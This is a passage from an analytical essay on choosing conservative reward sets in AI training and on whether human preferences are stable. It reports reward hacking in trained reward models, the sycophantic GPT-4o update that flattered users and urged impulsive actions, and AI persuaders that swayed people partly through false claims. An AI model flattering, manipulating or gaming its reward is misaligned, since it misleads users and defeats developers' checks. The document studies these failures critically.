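| 0.9 | 0.37 | −1,337 | −11.05 ↑ | −48.2 ↑ |

Only 13 of the 36 trained policies beat the reference policy, and no value of r led to an improvement in more than two tasks. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled method for choosing r. They suggest starting with a moderate value, because policies trained at about 0.3 or 0.4 in Tomato and Traffic still performed well when evaluated at other values. The results in the table support that advice for those two tasks but contradict it for the others. In Glucose, starting at 0.4 would have raised the patient's measured risk by about 42% compared with the reference controller. In Pandemic, the same choice gives −19.21, compared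 with −12.01 for the reference policy.

The results at low r are harder to explain. A low r should give more protection, yet at r = 0.1 the trained policy did worse than the reference policy in every task. Liu and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, but a cautious policy should stay close to the reference policy, and in Traffic, Pandemic and Glucose the training even started from it. An exact solution would have had a worst case of 0 or better, so at least part of the failure must come from the training. One possible cause is noise in the penalty, which the program has to estimate from samples. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy is √(1 − r²)/r, which is about 0.5 at r = 0.9 and about 10 at r = 0.1, so the same estimation error counts about twenty times as much at r = 0.1.

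ORPO's penalty weight changes only by a factor of about 2.3 over the same range of r, so its results barely change with r. In Tomato it earned less than 1 at all nine levels of r. It earned 9.10 when its weight was chosen using the true reward, which a real designer can't do. ORPO tuned this way also beat the max-min policy in Traffic (−666 against −750) and in the language task (16.51 against 16.32, with the reference at 15.97), but it fell below the reference policy in Pandemic. The max-min policy, at the r that Liu and colleagues selected for each task, beat the reference policy in all five.

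### Choosing r without seeing the true reward

Liu and colleagues describe a selection rule that doesn't use the true reward. They train a policy at each r, compute its worst case at that same r and keep the policy with the highest result. The rule selects r = 0.3 in Traffic, 0.7 in Pandemic and 0.9 in Glucose, as they report. In Tomato, the highest worst case is −0.72, at r = 0.2, but they used 0.4, where the worst case is −1.37. Every other level from 0.1 to 0.7 has a better worst case. The policy trained at 0.4 does have the highest true reward, but the rule isn't supposed to use that information.

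Behaviour that the reference policy never showed may explain the choice. The reported worst cases exclude this behaviour, which took up about 0.2% of the time at r = 0.2 but only 0.001% at r = 0.4. If it could score below about −300, the policy trained at r = 0.4 would have the better worst case. Either way, following the stated rule would have reduced the reward only slightly, since the policy trained at r = 0.2 earned 7.79. The rule would then have picked a policy better than the reference in all four tasks.

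Its results are better than the reasoning behind it. The study also evaluated four of the Tomato policies at several levels of r. The last row below comes from the formula.

| Tomato policy | True reward | Worst case at r = 0.1 | At 0.4 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.1 | 0.13 | −1.34 | −1.12 | −0.74 | −0.27 |
| Trained at 0.4 | 8.24 | −1.66 | −1.37 | −0.70 | −0.05 |
| Trained at 0.7 | 0.16 | −2.10 | −1.82 | −1.33 | −0.66 |
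| Trained at 0.9 | 0.37 | −9.10 | −8.92 | −7.60 | −5.49 |
| Reference policy | 5.96 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case score of the policy trained at 0.4 rises from −1.66 to −0.05 as the r used to evaluate it increases, although the policy's behaviour doesn't change. A higher r gives a milder worst case, at least when the policy earns a positive proxy score. The selection rule compares worst cases computed at different values of r, so it favours high values for a reason unrelated to how well the policies perform. Evaluating every policy at the same r removes that bias. In Traffic, this confirms the rule's choice, because the policy trained at 0.3 beats those trained at 0.5 and 0.9 at every r tested. But in Tomato, a designer who compared the policies at 0.1 or at 0.4 would pick the one trained at 0.1, which waters almost nothing.

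All the trained policies in this table have negative worst cases, as do the policies selected in the other tasks, where the values run from −0.10 for the language model to −268 in Traffic. A designer who chose by worst case alone would therefore keep the reference policy every time. Theorem 1 can't explain why the selected policies earned more true reward, because a negative worst case only limits how much could be lost.

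Even that limit is doubtful, because the reported worst cases can't serve as guarantees about the reported true rewards. On the study's standardised scale, the Tomato policy trained at 0.1 earns about 11.7 standard deviations less true reward than the reference policy, but its worst case is no lower than −1.34 at any of the four levels. The theorem would rule out so large a loss if the true reward belonged to the set at any of these levels, and the policy spent too little time on unseen behaviour (0.14%) to account for it. The estimated worst cases may be too optimistic, or the two figures may not be on the same scale. The mismatch is even larger for Glucose.

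The second condition of the theorem is also hard to check in the larger simulations, where the program has to learn to recognise behaviour that the reference policy never showed. The program found none in Pandemic or Glucose, but the researchers warn that it may have missed rare cases. In Tomato they could count such behaviour directly. The max-min policy showed less of it than a version of ORPO with better-trained estimates, but its worst-case score on familiar behaviour was lower (−1.37 against −1.09). It does better overall only if unseen behaviour could score below about −13,500.

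### Two proposals for setting r

The first proposal is to estimate r from a sample of the reference policy's actions for which the designer knows the true reward. The sample correlation estimates r, and Fisher's z-transformation gives a confidence interval. If the sample correlation is 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63 with 100 independent labels, and from about 0.45 to 0.55 with 1,000. The designer can train at the lower end of the interval for extra caution, or allow every r in it.

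This is a sizing rule in the statistical sense, because the interval has a stated probability of containing the true correlation. Calculating it requires true rewards, and the labels must be nearly independent, which successive steps of one simulation are not. The interval also applies only to the reference policy's behaviour, so it doesn't measure how the proxy performs on other behaviour.

The second proposal is minimax regret over r. A policy's regret at a given r is the best worst case any policy achieves at that r, minus the policy's own worst case. The designer picks the policy whose largest regret across all levels is smallest. This makes different levels comparable, because each policy is compared only with others judged at the same r. Liu and colleagues leave the proposal for future work, but their Tomato figures allow a rough trial. Among the four trained policies, the one trained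 at 0.1 has a largest regret of 0.22 and the one trained at 0.4 has 0.32, so the rule picks the former, which has a true reward of 0.13. If the reference policy is also an option, the rule picks it instead, with zero regret. Both choices depend on the worst cases, so a better way of choosing r can't make up for worst cases that are unreliable.

### Features that training left out

A second version of the method, Linear Max-Min, assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. It then looks for the worst case only among weights that fit r. This restriction rules out many implausible reward functions, but it also rules out the true one if a relevant feature is missing.

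Liu and colleagues tested this by recomputing the worst case with the features of the true reward, including one that was absent from the policies' training. This new feature was commute time in Traffic and political cost in Pandemic.

| Policy | Traffic, training features | Traffic, true features | Pandemic, training features | Pandemic, true features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
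| Max-Min | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Linear Max-Min | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

Linear Max-Min has a positive worst case in both tasks when the feature list is complete, so it beats the reference policy by this measure. When the missing feature is included, both worst cases turn negative, and in Traffic it falls behind the more general Max-Min. Max-Min's scores don't change, but in Pandemic this is partly luck, because nothing in its training accounted for political cost, the missing feature. Its policy happened to incur none, so adding the feature couldn't lower its score.

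Linear Max-Min still earned more true reward than Max-Min in both tasks (−675 against −750 in Traffic, and −9.90 against −11.01 in Pandemic). A policy with a lower worst case may do better under the reward that actually applies. The researchers could run this test only because each simulation had a known true reward, so they knew which feature was missing. The ministry, whose plan N closes a hospital that nobody had asked about, has no complete list to test against.

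In a further test, the researchers drew 1,000 sets of feature weights at each r and averaged each policy's reward over them. Max-Min had the highest average and the smallest spread over a wide range of r in both tasks. The researchers sampled the weights uniformly between 0 and 1 and discarded those that didn't fit r, so the results are evidence about typical performance under that choice of sampling.

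### Small sets of trained reward models

Other researchers replace the infinite set with a small set of trained reward models, called an ensemble. In an early study, *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

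The models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. The largest ones identified the preferred summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But two models with different pretraining chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue. Training a system against one of the reward models reduced their agreement further. Similar accuracy on ordinary outputs therefore doesn't show how much reward models will disagree about the outputs that optimisation selects.

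Eisenstein and colleagues also had to work with reward models that lacked a common unit. The models were trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and adding a constant to all of a model's scores for that prompt doesn't change those comparisons. The lowest score in an ensemble could therefore depend on arbitrary constants. The researchers removed most of this arbitrariness by training each model to make the two rewards in a pair add up to about zero.

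Ensembles of five resisted reward hacking better than single models. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than those that differed only in fine-tuning, so the number of members is a poor measure of how much protection an ensemble gives. Taking the minimum score, which is maximin over the ensemble, generally did worse than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Some failures persisted under every way of combining the scores because all the members made the same mistake. Systems trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock formats.

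In their language task, Liu and colleagues tested an ensemble that averaged five small reward models differing only in fine-tuning. The resulting policy earned a true reward of 16.12, compared with 16.32 for Max-Min and 15.97 for the reference policy. Eisenstein and colleagues had found this to be the weaker type of ensemble, so a more varied one might have done better.

### Distributions and confidence intervals for learned rewards

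Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several ways of combining an ensemble's scores correspond to different values of a single parameter, β. They treat the reward of an answer as a probability distribution. An imagined adversary can shift probability towards low rewards, with a penalty of β for each unit of divergence from the original distribution. The answer's effective reward is −β ln E[exp(−R/β)], where R is the uncertain reward and E is the average over its original distribution.

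The formula gives the mean when β is very large, because the distribution barely changes, and the minimum as β approaches zero. If the distribution is normal, the result is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Suppose four reward models score an answer at 1 and a fifth scores it at −1. The mean is 0.6 and the sample variance is 0.8.

| β | Exact effective reward | Bell-curve formula |
|---|---|---|
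| 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −3.40 |

At β = 0.1, the bell-curve formula gives a score far below that of the harshest model. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores provide little information about the rest of the distribution's shape. Even the variance is hard to estimate from so few scores. With five models, the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%, and reducing that to 10% would take about 200 models, even if the scores followed a bell curve.

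Lowering β has the same effect as enlarging a set, so designers still need a rule for choosing β. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues suggest reusing the coefficient that already penalises the system for moving away from its reference policy, though they acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes. Their argument is mathematical, and they report no experiments that support this choice. The argument also requires the distribution to reflect the reward model's real errors, which someone would have to check against rewards known to be correct.

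Statistical theory can supply a distribution without an ensemble. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features with one true set of weights. People who compare answers differ in how reliably they prefer the one with the higher reward, and the method estimates this reliability from information about each person. It then puts a confidence interval around every answer's reward. The system generates several answers and returns the one whose interval has the highest lower limit.

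For instance, if one answer has an estimated reward of 1.0 ± 0.5 and another has 0.8 ± 0.2, the system returns the second because its lower limit is higher (0.6 against 0.5). With four times as many comparisons, both intervals would be about half as wide. If the estimates stayed the same, the lower limits would be 0.75 and 0.7, and the system would return the first. Liu, Lu and Sun prove that the expected shortfall from the best available answer shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They report that the method did better in their experiments than the usual one of choosing by point estimate.

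A 95% interval has a clear meaning in this model, because the model assumes there is a true reward for the interval to cover. That assumption largely determines how the model treats disagreement between people. Suppose the true weight is taken to be w = 0.6, and a citizen holds 0.2. She ranks four of the six possible pairs of health plans in the opposite order to the true reward. If the recorded information identifies people like her, the model can fit their answers by giving them a reliability below zero, which Liu, Lu and Sun interpret as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. More data would then narrow the interval around the other citizens' values, and her disagreement would count as a defect in her judgement.

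### Where the true reward comes from

All these experiments depend on a true reward fixed in advance. In Traffic it was a formula over commute time, acceleration and gaps between vehicles. In the language task it was a larger reward model, itself a proxy for human judgement. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model trained on the same data as the smaller ones, and added a separate language model as a judge because the larger model might share the smaller ones' errors. Liu, Lu and Sun built a true set of weights into their statistical model. None of them tests a case where no true reward exists, or where several people hold different ones and nobody has the standing to choose between them.

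Correlation-based sets run into trouble when they must cover several citizens with different values. Suppose the ministry uses w = 0.6 as its proxy, and its reference policy picks each of the four health plans equally often. The proxy's correlation with a citizen's values is then about 0.98 for a citizen with w = 0.7, 0.91 for one with w = 0.5, and −0.35 for one with w = 0.2. With more labels, the ministry could estimate each correlation more precisely, but it would still have to decide which citizens' labels to collect. If it pooled them, it would get a single correlation r that might not match any citizen's, and the set built from that r could leave out the values of all three.

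## Studies of people and of deployed systems: do stated values behave like measurements of a fixed quantity?

Outside a simulation, researchers can't look up the true weight a citizen places on a value, but they can check whether her answers behave like readings of a fixed quantity. If someone weighs a crate several times, the readings scatter around one figure, other scales roughly agree, and the weighing doesn't make the crate heavier. Researchers can run similar checks on people by asking the same person again, comparing people with each other, and measuring how contact with an AI system affects their answers.

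### The same question, ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people in ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of invented patients, who differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their dependents and their time on the waiting list. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers intended three of these pairs to be easy and three to divide opinion. They analysed only people who had given at least 300 of the 600 answers, which left 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

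A person's stability on a pair is the share of her answers that went to the patient she chose more often, so it can't fall below 50%. The table shows the second study. Its last column is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Repeated pair | Answers favouring the more popular patient | Average stability | Chance that two answers from one person differ |
|---|---|---|---|
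| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 2% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 1% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 1% |
| Hard 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 21% |
| Hard 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 20% |
| Hard 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 18% |

Only five of the 52 people answered all six pairs the same way every time. In the first study, only one pair really divided opinion, and its average stability was 89.7%. Boerstler and colleagues report 10–18% instability on the controversial pairs in their abstract, but the averages in their tables run from 10% to 14%. The last column matters more for a designer who surveys people once, because about a fifth of the answers to hard questions would change if the designer repeated the survey.

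Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. On the second hard pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds to give answers that went against their usual choice, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others. The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and used the weights to score the patients. On the hard pairs, people were less stable when the two patients' scores were close (the correlation between the score gap and stability was 0.43). The researchers cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8–20% of participants changed their minds about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

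People's choices between AI responses show a similar pattern. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They were less consistent on pairs where they had first called one response "slightly better" than on pairs where they had called it "much better", so the researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences.

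That makes the test cleaner, but answers to close calls are also the most informative about a person's weights, as Boerstler and colleagues point out. Every citizen prefers plan M to the status quo, so asking about that pair reveals nothing about w. Asking about A and M reveals whether a citizen's weight is above or below 5/9, and she is most likely to waver if it is near 5/9. A designer who discards unstable answers will lose much of the evidence about where the boundary lies.

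### Noise or a change of mind

Suppose two citizens each choose between A and M ten times. One answers A, A, M, A, A, M, A, A, A, M. The other answers A seven times and then M three times. Both have a stability of 70%, but the first seems to be wavering and the second seems to have changed her mind. The kidney study's stability score ignores the order of the answers, so it can't tell them apart.

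Researchers can separate slips from changes of mind by repeating a question within one sitting and again after a delay. Let d₀ be the share of people whose two answers differ within a sitting, and d the share whose answers differ a month apart. If slips are independent and equally common for everyone, the share of people who changed their minds is (d − d₀)/(1 − 2d₀). With d₀ at 10% and d at 18%, that is 0.08/0.8, or 10%. If some people remember their first answer and repeat it, d₀ will be too low and the estimate of changed minds too high.

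Moods complicate this because they can last through a session and be gone the next day. A third session helps separate moods from lasting changes of mind. If only moods vary, disagreement between answers rises after a day or so and then levels off, whereas lasting changes of mind make it grow as the gap between sessions gets longer. The second kidney study showed each repeated pair twice in every session, so its design can support comparisons both within and between sessions.

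Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and checked how often two models would give the kidney to the same patient, across all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed 79.6% of the time. For an imaginary participant who always followed one fixed rule, the figure was 88.6% rather than 100%, because 60 answers are too few to fit a model exactly. The researchers take the gap between real and imaginary participants as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. But random slips would also reduce agreement, so the comparison doesn't establish this.

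Models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time, about six points less than models of the same person. The gap would probably be wider if the models in both comparisons were equally precise, because the researchers fitted the models for different people to all of each person's sessions, which made them more precise than the same-person models.

Confirming that choices are noisy doesn't establish whether to treat the noise as random utility or as reporting error. If a citizen picks A over M 86% of the time, her weight may vary from day to day around 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Or her weight may stay at exactly 0.6 while she misjudges the difference between the plans, with errors that have a standard deviation of about 0.37 points.

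Repeating a question also can't reveal an error that comes from the question itself. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering. Methods of asking that should be equivalent can produce systematically different answers, and sometimes opposite rankings. For instance, a citizen might choose plan A over plan M, yet name a larger budget for M when asked how much each plan deserves. If she gave the same answers every time, repeating either question wouldn't reveal that her ranking depends on how she is asked.

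People may have no settled view on a complex and unfamiliar issue, in which case the interviewer's questions help to create one. If the wording pushes everyone the same way, their answers share an error that researchers can find only by varying how they ask. Boerstler and colleagues varied only the order of presentation, so their stability figures apply to one way of posing the choice.

### Disagreement that more answers would not remove

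On the second hard pair in the kidney study, 52.9% of all answers favoured one patient. This near-even split could mean everyone was undecided, or that people held firm and opposite views. If each participant had answered at random with those odds, average stability over 20 repetitions would have been about 59%. The observed average was 86.4%, so most participants clearly favoured one patient or the other.

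In the published figures, answers split 52.9 to 47.1, which gives a variance of 0.249. Variation within each person's own answers accounts for about 0.10 of this, or about 40%, and differences between people account for the other 60%. Asking each person more often would average out the variation within people but not the differences between them. The 60% estimate is rough because it rests on only 52 participants and one question, but a designer can't make it at all from a survey that asks everyone once.

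An estimate of people's average preference can be highly reliable even when they remain split. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about how advertisements appear in AI responses. When the researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated overall preferences from each, the halves agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones. The average is therefore trustworthy, but people may still disagree with it. If 55% of citizens prefer A to M, two large random samples will both come out near 55%, and 45% of citizens will still disagree with the result.

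Asking people to check their answers can remove some errors. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, and explained their answers. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 after annotators reviewed their own labels and to 0.69 after they reviewed each other's. The researchers treat some of the remaining disagreement as legitimate variation.

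The same procedure would be riskier with moral weights, because an answer that a citizen's neighbours reject may be a minority view rather than a mistake. If she withdraws the answer herself on reflection, she has probably corrected a mistake.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides disagreement over similar labels into parts due to the item, the annotator and the relations between annotators. Some pairs of annotators consistently agreed and others consistently diverged, which random slips alone would not produce. The researchers conclude that this pattern makes it harder to assume a single correct answer. However, people who learned the same mistake would also keep agreeing with each other, even if there were a single correct answer.

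In the largest of these studies, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people to choose between AI responses. The samples were nationally representative and came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose among four responses to each. For most requests, three of the responses were written to fit one of two scales used in research on world values, with one response near each end and a balanced one. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. The researchers scored people on each scale by averaging their choices.

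In every country, people's scores centred on "balanced" but spread widely in all directions. Almost all English responses from 21 language models fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring models on both scales.

Some of the spread among people is probably noise. If the requests were divided evenly between the two scales, each person's score on a scale would come from about seven choices. The score of a person who picked at random among the three written responses would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the observed standard deviation were 0.20, the standard deviation of people's underlying preferences could be as low as 0.13. The models' scores were averaged over all the requests, so they had less of this noise. This can explain part of the difference in spread, but not why the models' scores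 are in one corner.

Developers usually collect comparisons by generating several responses from a model and asking people to choose among them. The study also found that this method often leaves out responses that express certain values. When the researchers generated four responses independently, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, and one that emphasised security 30% of the time. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

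An annotator can't reveal a preference for a traditional response if all four options are secular. If a method keeps every value function consistent with the answers, the set will still include functions that differ widely in how they value tradition. If designers instead fit a single function, they may mistake the missing evidence for agreement. Zhang and colleagues used their approach to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, with at least ten people answering each of 2,582 prompts. This overlap lets designers measure disagreement on each prompt, but they would need repeated answers from the same people to separate disagreement from noise in individual answers.

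*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) instead started from a values survey covering 92 countries and converted the answers into about 500,000 artificial comparisons representing people in 20 countries. Training models on these comparisons reduced their distance from a target country's profile by up to 27.7% relative to strong alternatives. In a blind test, 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting responses more representative of their national values. The dataset is useful for steering a model, but it can't be used to measure how often people disagree about AI responses, because nobody made the comparisons in it.

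### What a persuasive conversation changes

An AI system could change a person's opinion of a policy, her rating of the system's answers, or the values behind both. Suppose a citizen with a weight of 0.5 scores plan M at 5.5 and plan A at 5, so she prefers M. An assistant convinces her that A would also score 2 on pain relief, which raises A to 6, and she now supports A. A survey of opinions about the plans would record a large change, but a survey of weights would record none because hers is still 0.5.

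Experiments on persuasion mostly measure opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

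In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved agreement by about 13.9 points more than the control conversation. Elite competitive debaters moved it by 8.3 points, or 9.7 after training against the AI that had beaten them, and ordinary recruits moved it by 4.7. Among people who began opposed to the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI came to support it, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes.

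The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human message lengths and writing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than the trained debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This suggests that many people changed their beliefs about the policies partly because of false information. But Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether each claim persuaded people a little or a long list of claims simply made the case look strong.

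*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which AI systems also persuaded people, including voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, mainly through facts. One study it cites found that messages written to suit a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but another found that such tailoring had only small effects.

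Most of the change in the 2026 experiments faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy, and 2,782 of them re-rated their agreement. Among these people, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

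The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

A donation is stronger evidence of commitment than a rating, but it depends on a donor's beliefs as well as their values. The AI had instructions to explain what donations achieve, so donors may have learned that a pound achieves more than they had thought, without caring more about children. To measure values separately, researchers could ask people to choose between fictional plans with stated results, both before and after a conversation. The facts would then be the same both times, so a lasting difference from the control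 group would be better evidence that the conversation changed how much weight people give to those results.

The experiments also tested systems that were instructed to persuade people in short conversations. An ordinary assistant may not try to persuade anyone, but a person might consult it every day for years. The decay over ten months doesn't show whether the effect would accumulate with repeated contact.

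### Ratings of assistants in use

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

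The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results.

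The trial with users was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of rating used in training. If people rate agreeable answers too highly, the error affects both the training and the trial, and a larger trial would only have measured it more precisely. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback (quoted in Willison, 2025) and wrote that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference".

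The episode shows that optimising for ratings can change a system's behaviour in ways its developer later rejects. OpenAI's account contains no measurement of users' values before and after the update, so it is not evidence that the update changed those values.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They used language models to label conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or lead her to make judgements that are not true to her values or to act against them. They called these effects "potential" because they could rarely tell from a conversation what happened next.

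Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rate of severe potential to distort value judgements and actions was lower but still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. In a typical severe case involving value judgements, a user repeatedly asked whether her partner was abusive or she was in the wrong, and accepted the assistant's verdict.

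The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs of actions that users regretted in 0.018%. They found no cases of distorted value judgements in this sample, but their method could detect a case only if the user recognised the harm within the same conversation. It would miss someone like Bob, who is happy with his new outlook after the system converts him.

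The labels are approximate. More than 95% of the model's labels fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. The study also had no comparison group and could not follow a user from one conversation to the next.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those with signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average where there were signs of distorted value judgements or actions, often because users had expressed regret. Ratings can therefore reveal harms that users notice, but users may give high ratings to conversations when they don't notice the harm.

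Training on human preferences does not necessarily amplify this behaviour much. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite it, generated 32 responses to each and selected the ones that a standard preference model scored highest. This selection did not substantially change the share of problematic responses.

In the rated sample, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, because the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. A designer therefore can't convert the trend into a monthly rate at which people's values change.

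### Error rates, spread and drift as inputs

A designer who has measured the error rate can avoid mistaking noise for disagreement. Suppose 1,000 citizens all hold a weight of exactly 0.6, and each reports it once with an error that follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the error is 0.04, the figure that matched a stability of 86%, the reports will typically run from about 0.47 to 0.73. Over that interval maximin picks M, although every citizen prefers A. Surveying more people would widen the interval.

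If the ministry asked each citizen sixteen times and averaged her answers, the range would shrink to about 0.57 to 0.63, and maximin would pick A. But if one citizen really held 0.5, her average would stay close to 0.5, the range would extend to include it, and maximin would pick M again. Averaging repeated answers therefore helps to size a set from a range of reports, provided that the errors are independent.

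A health ministry can estimate the spread between groups from surveys like that of Zhang and colleagues, once it subtracts the noise within each person. But those data place people on scales of traditional and secular values, and the ministry would need answers about its own trade-off. It would also have to offer respondents options that differ on every disputed value, and the resulting shares would still measure only representation.

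Drift is harder to detect in the lowest and highest weights, which determine the interval, than in the average. If the ministry surveys the same 1,000 citizens twice, the difference between one person's two reports has a standard deviation of about 0.057. The average difference is accurate to about 0.002, so the ministry could easily detect an average shift of 0.02. But noise would hide a shift of that size in a single citizen with one of the lowest weights. Asking her sixteen times in each survey would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.014, which is still large compared with the shift.

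None of these studies measures how much a moral weight drifts per month. The persuasion experiments come closest because they followed up after ten months, but they measured points of agreement with a policy. A ministry could estimate the monthly drift by using the same kind of control group and follow-up and asking about plans whose results are stated.
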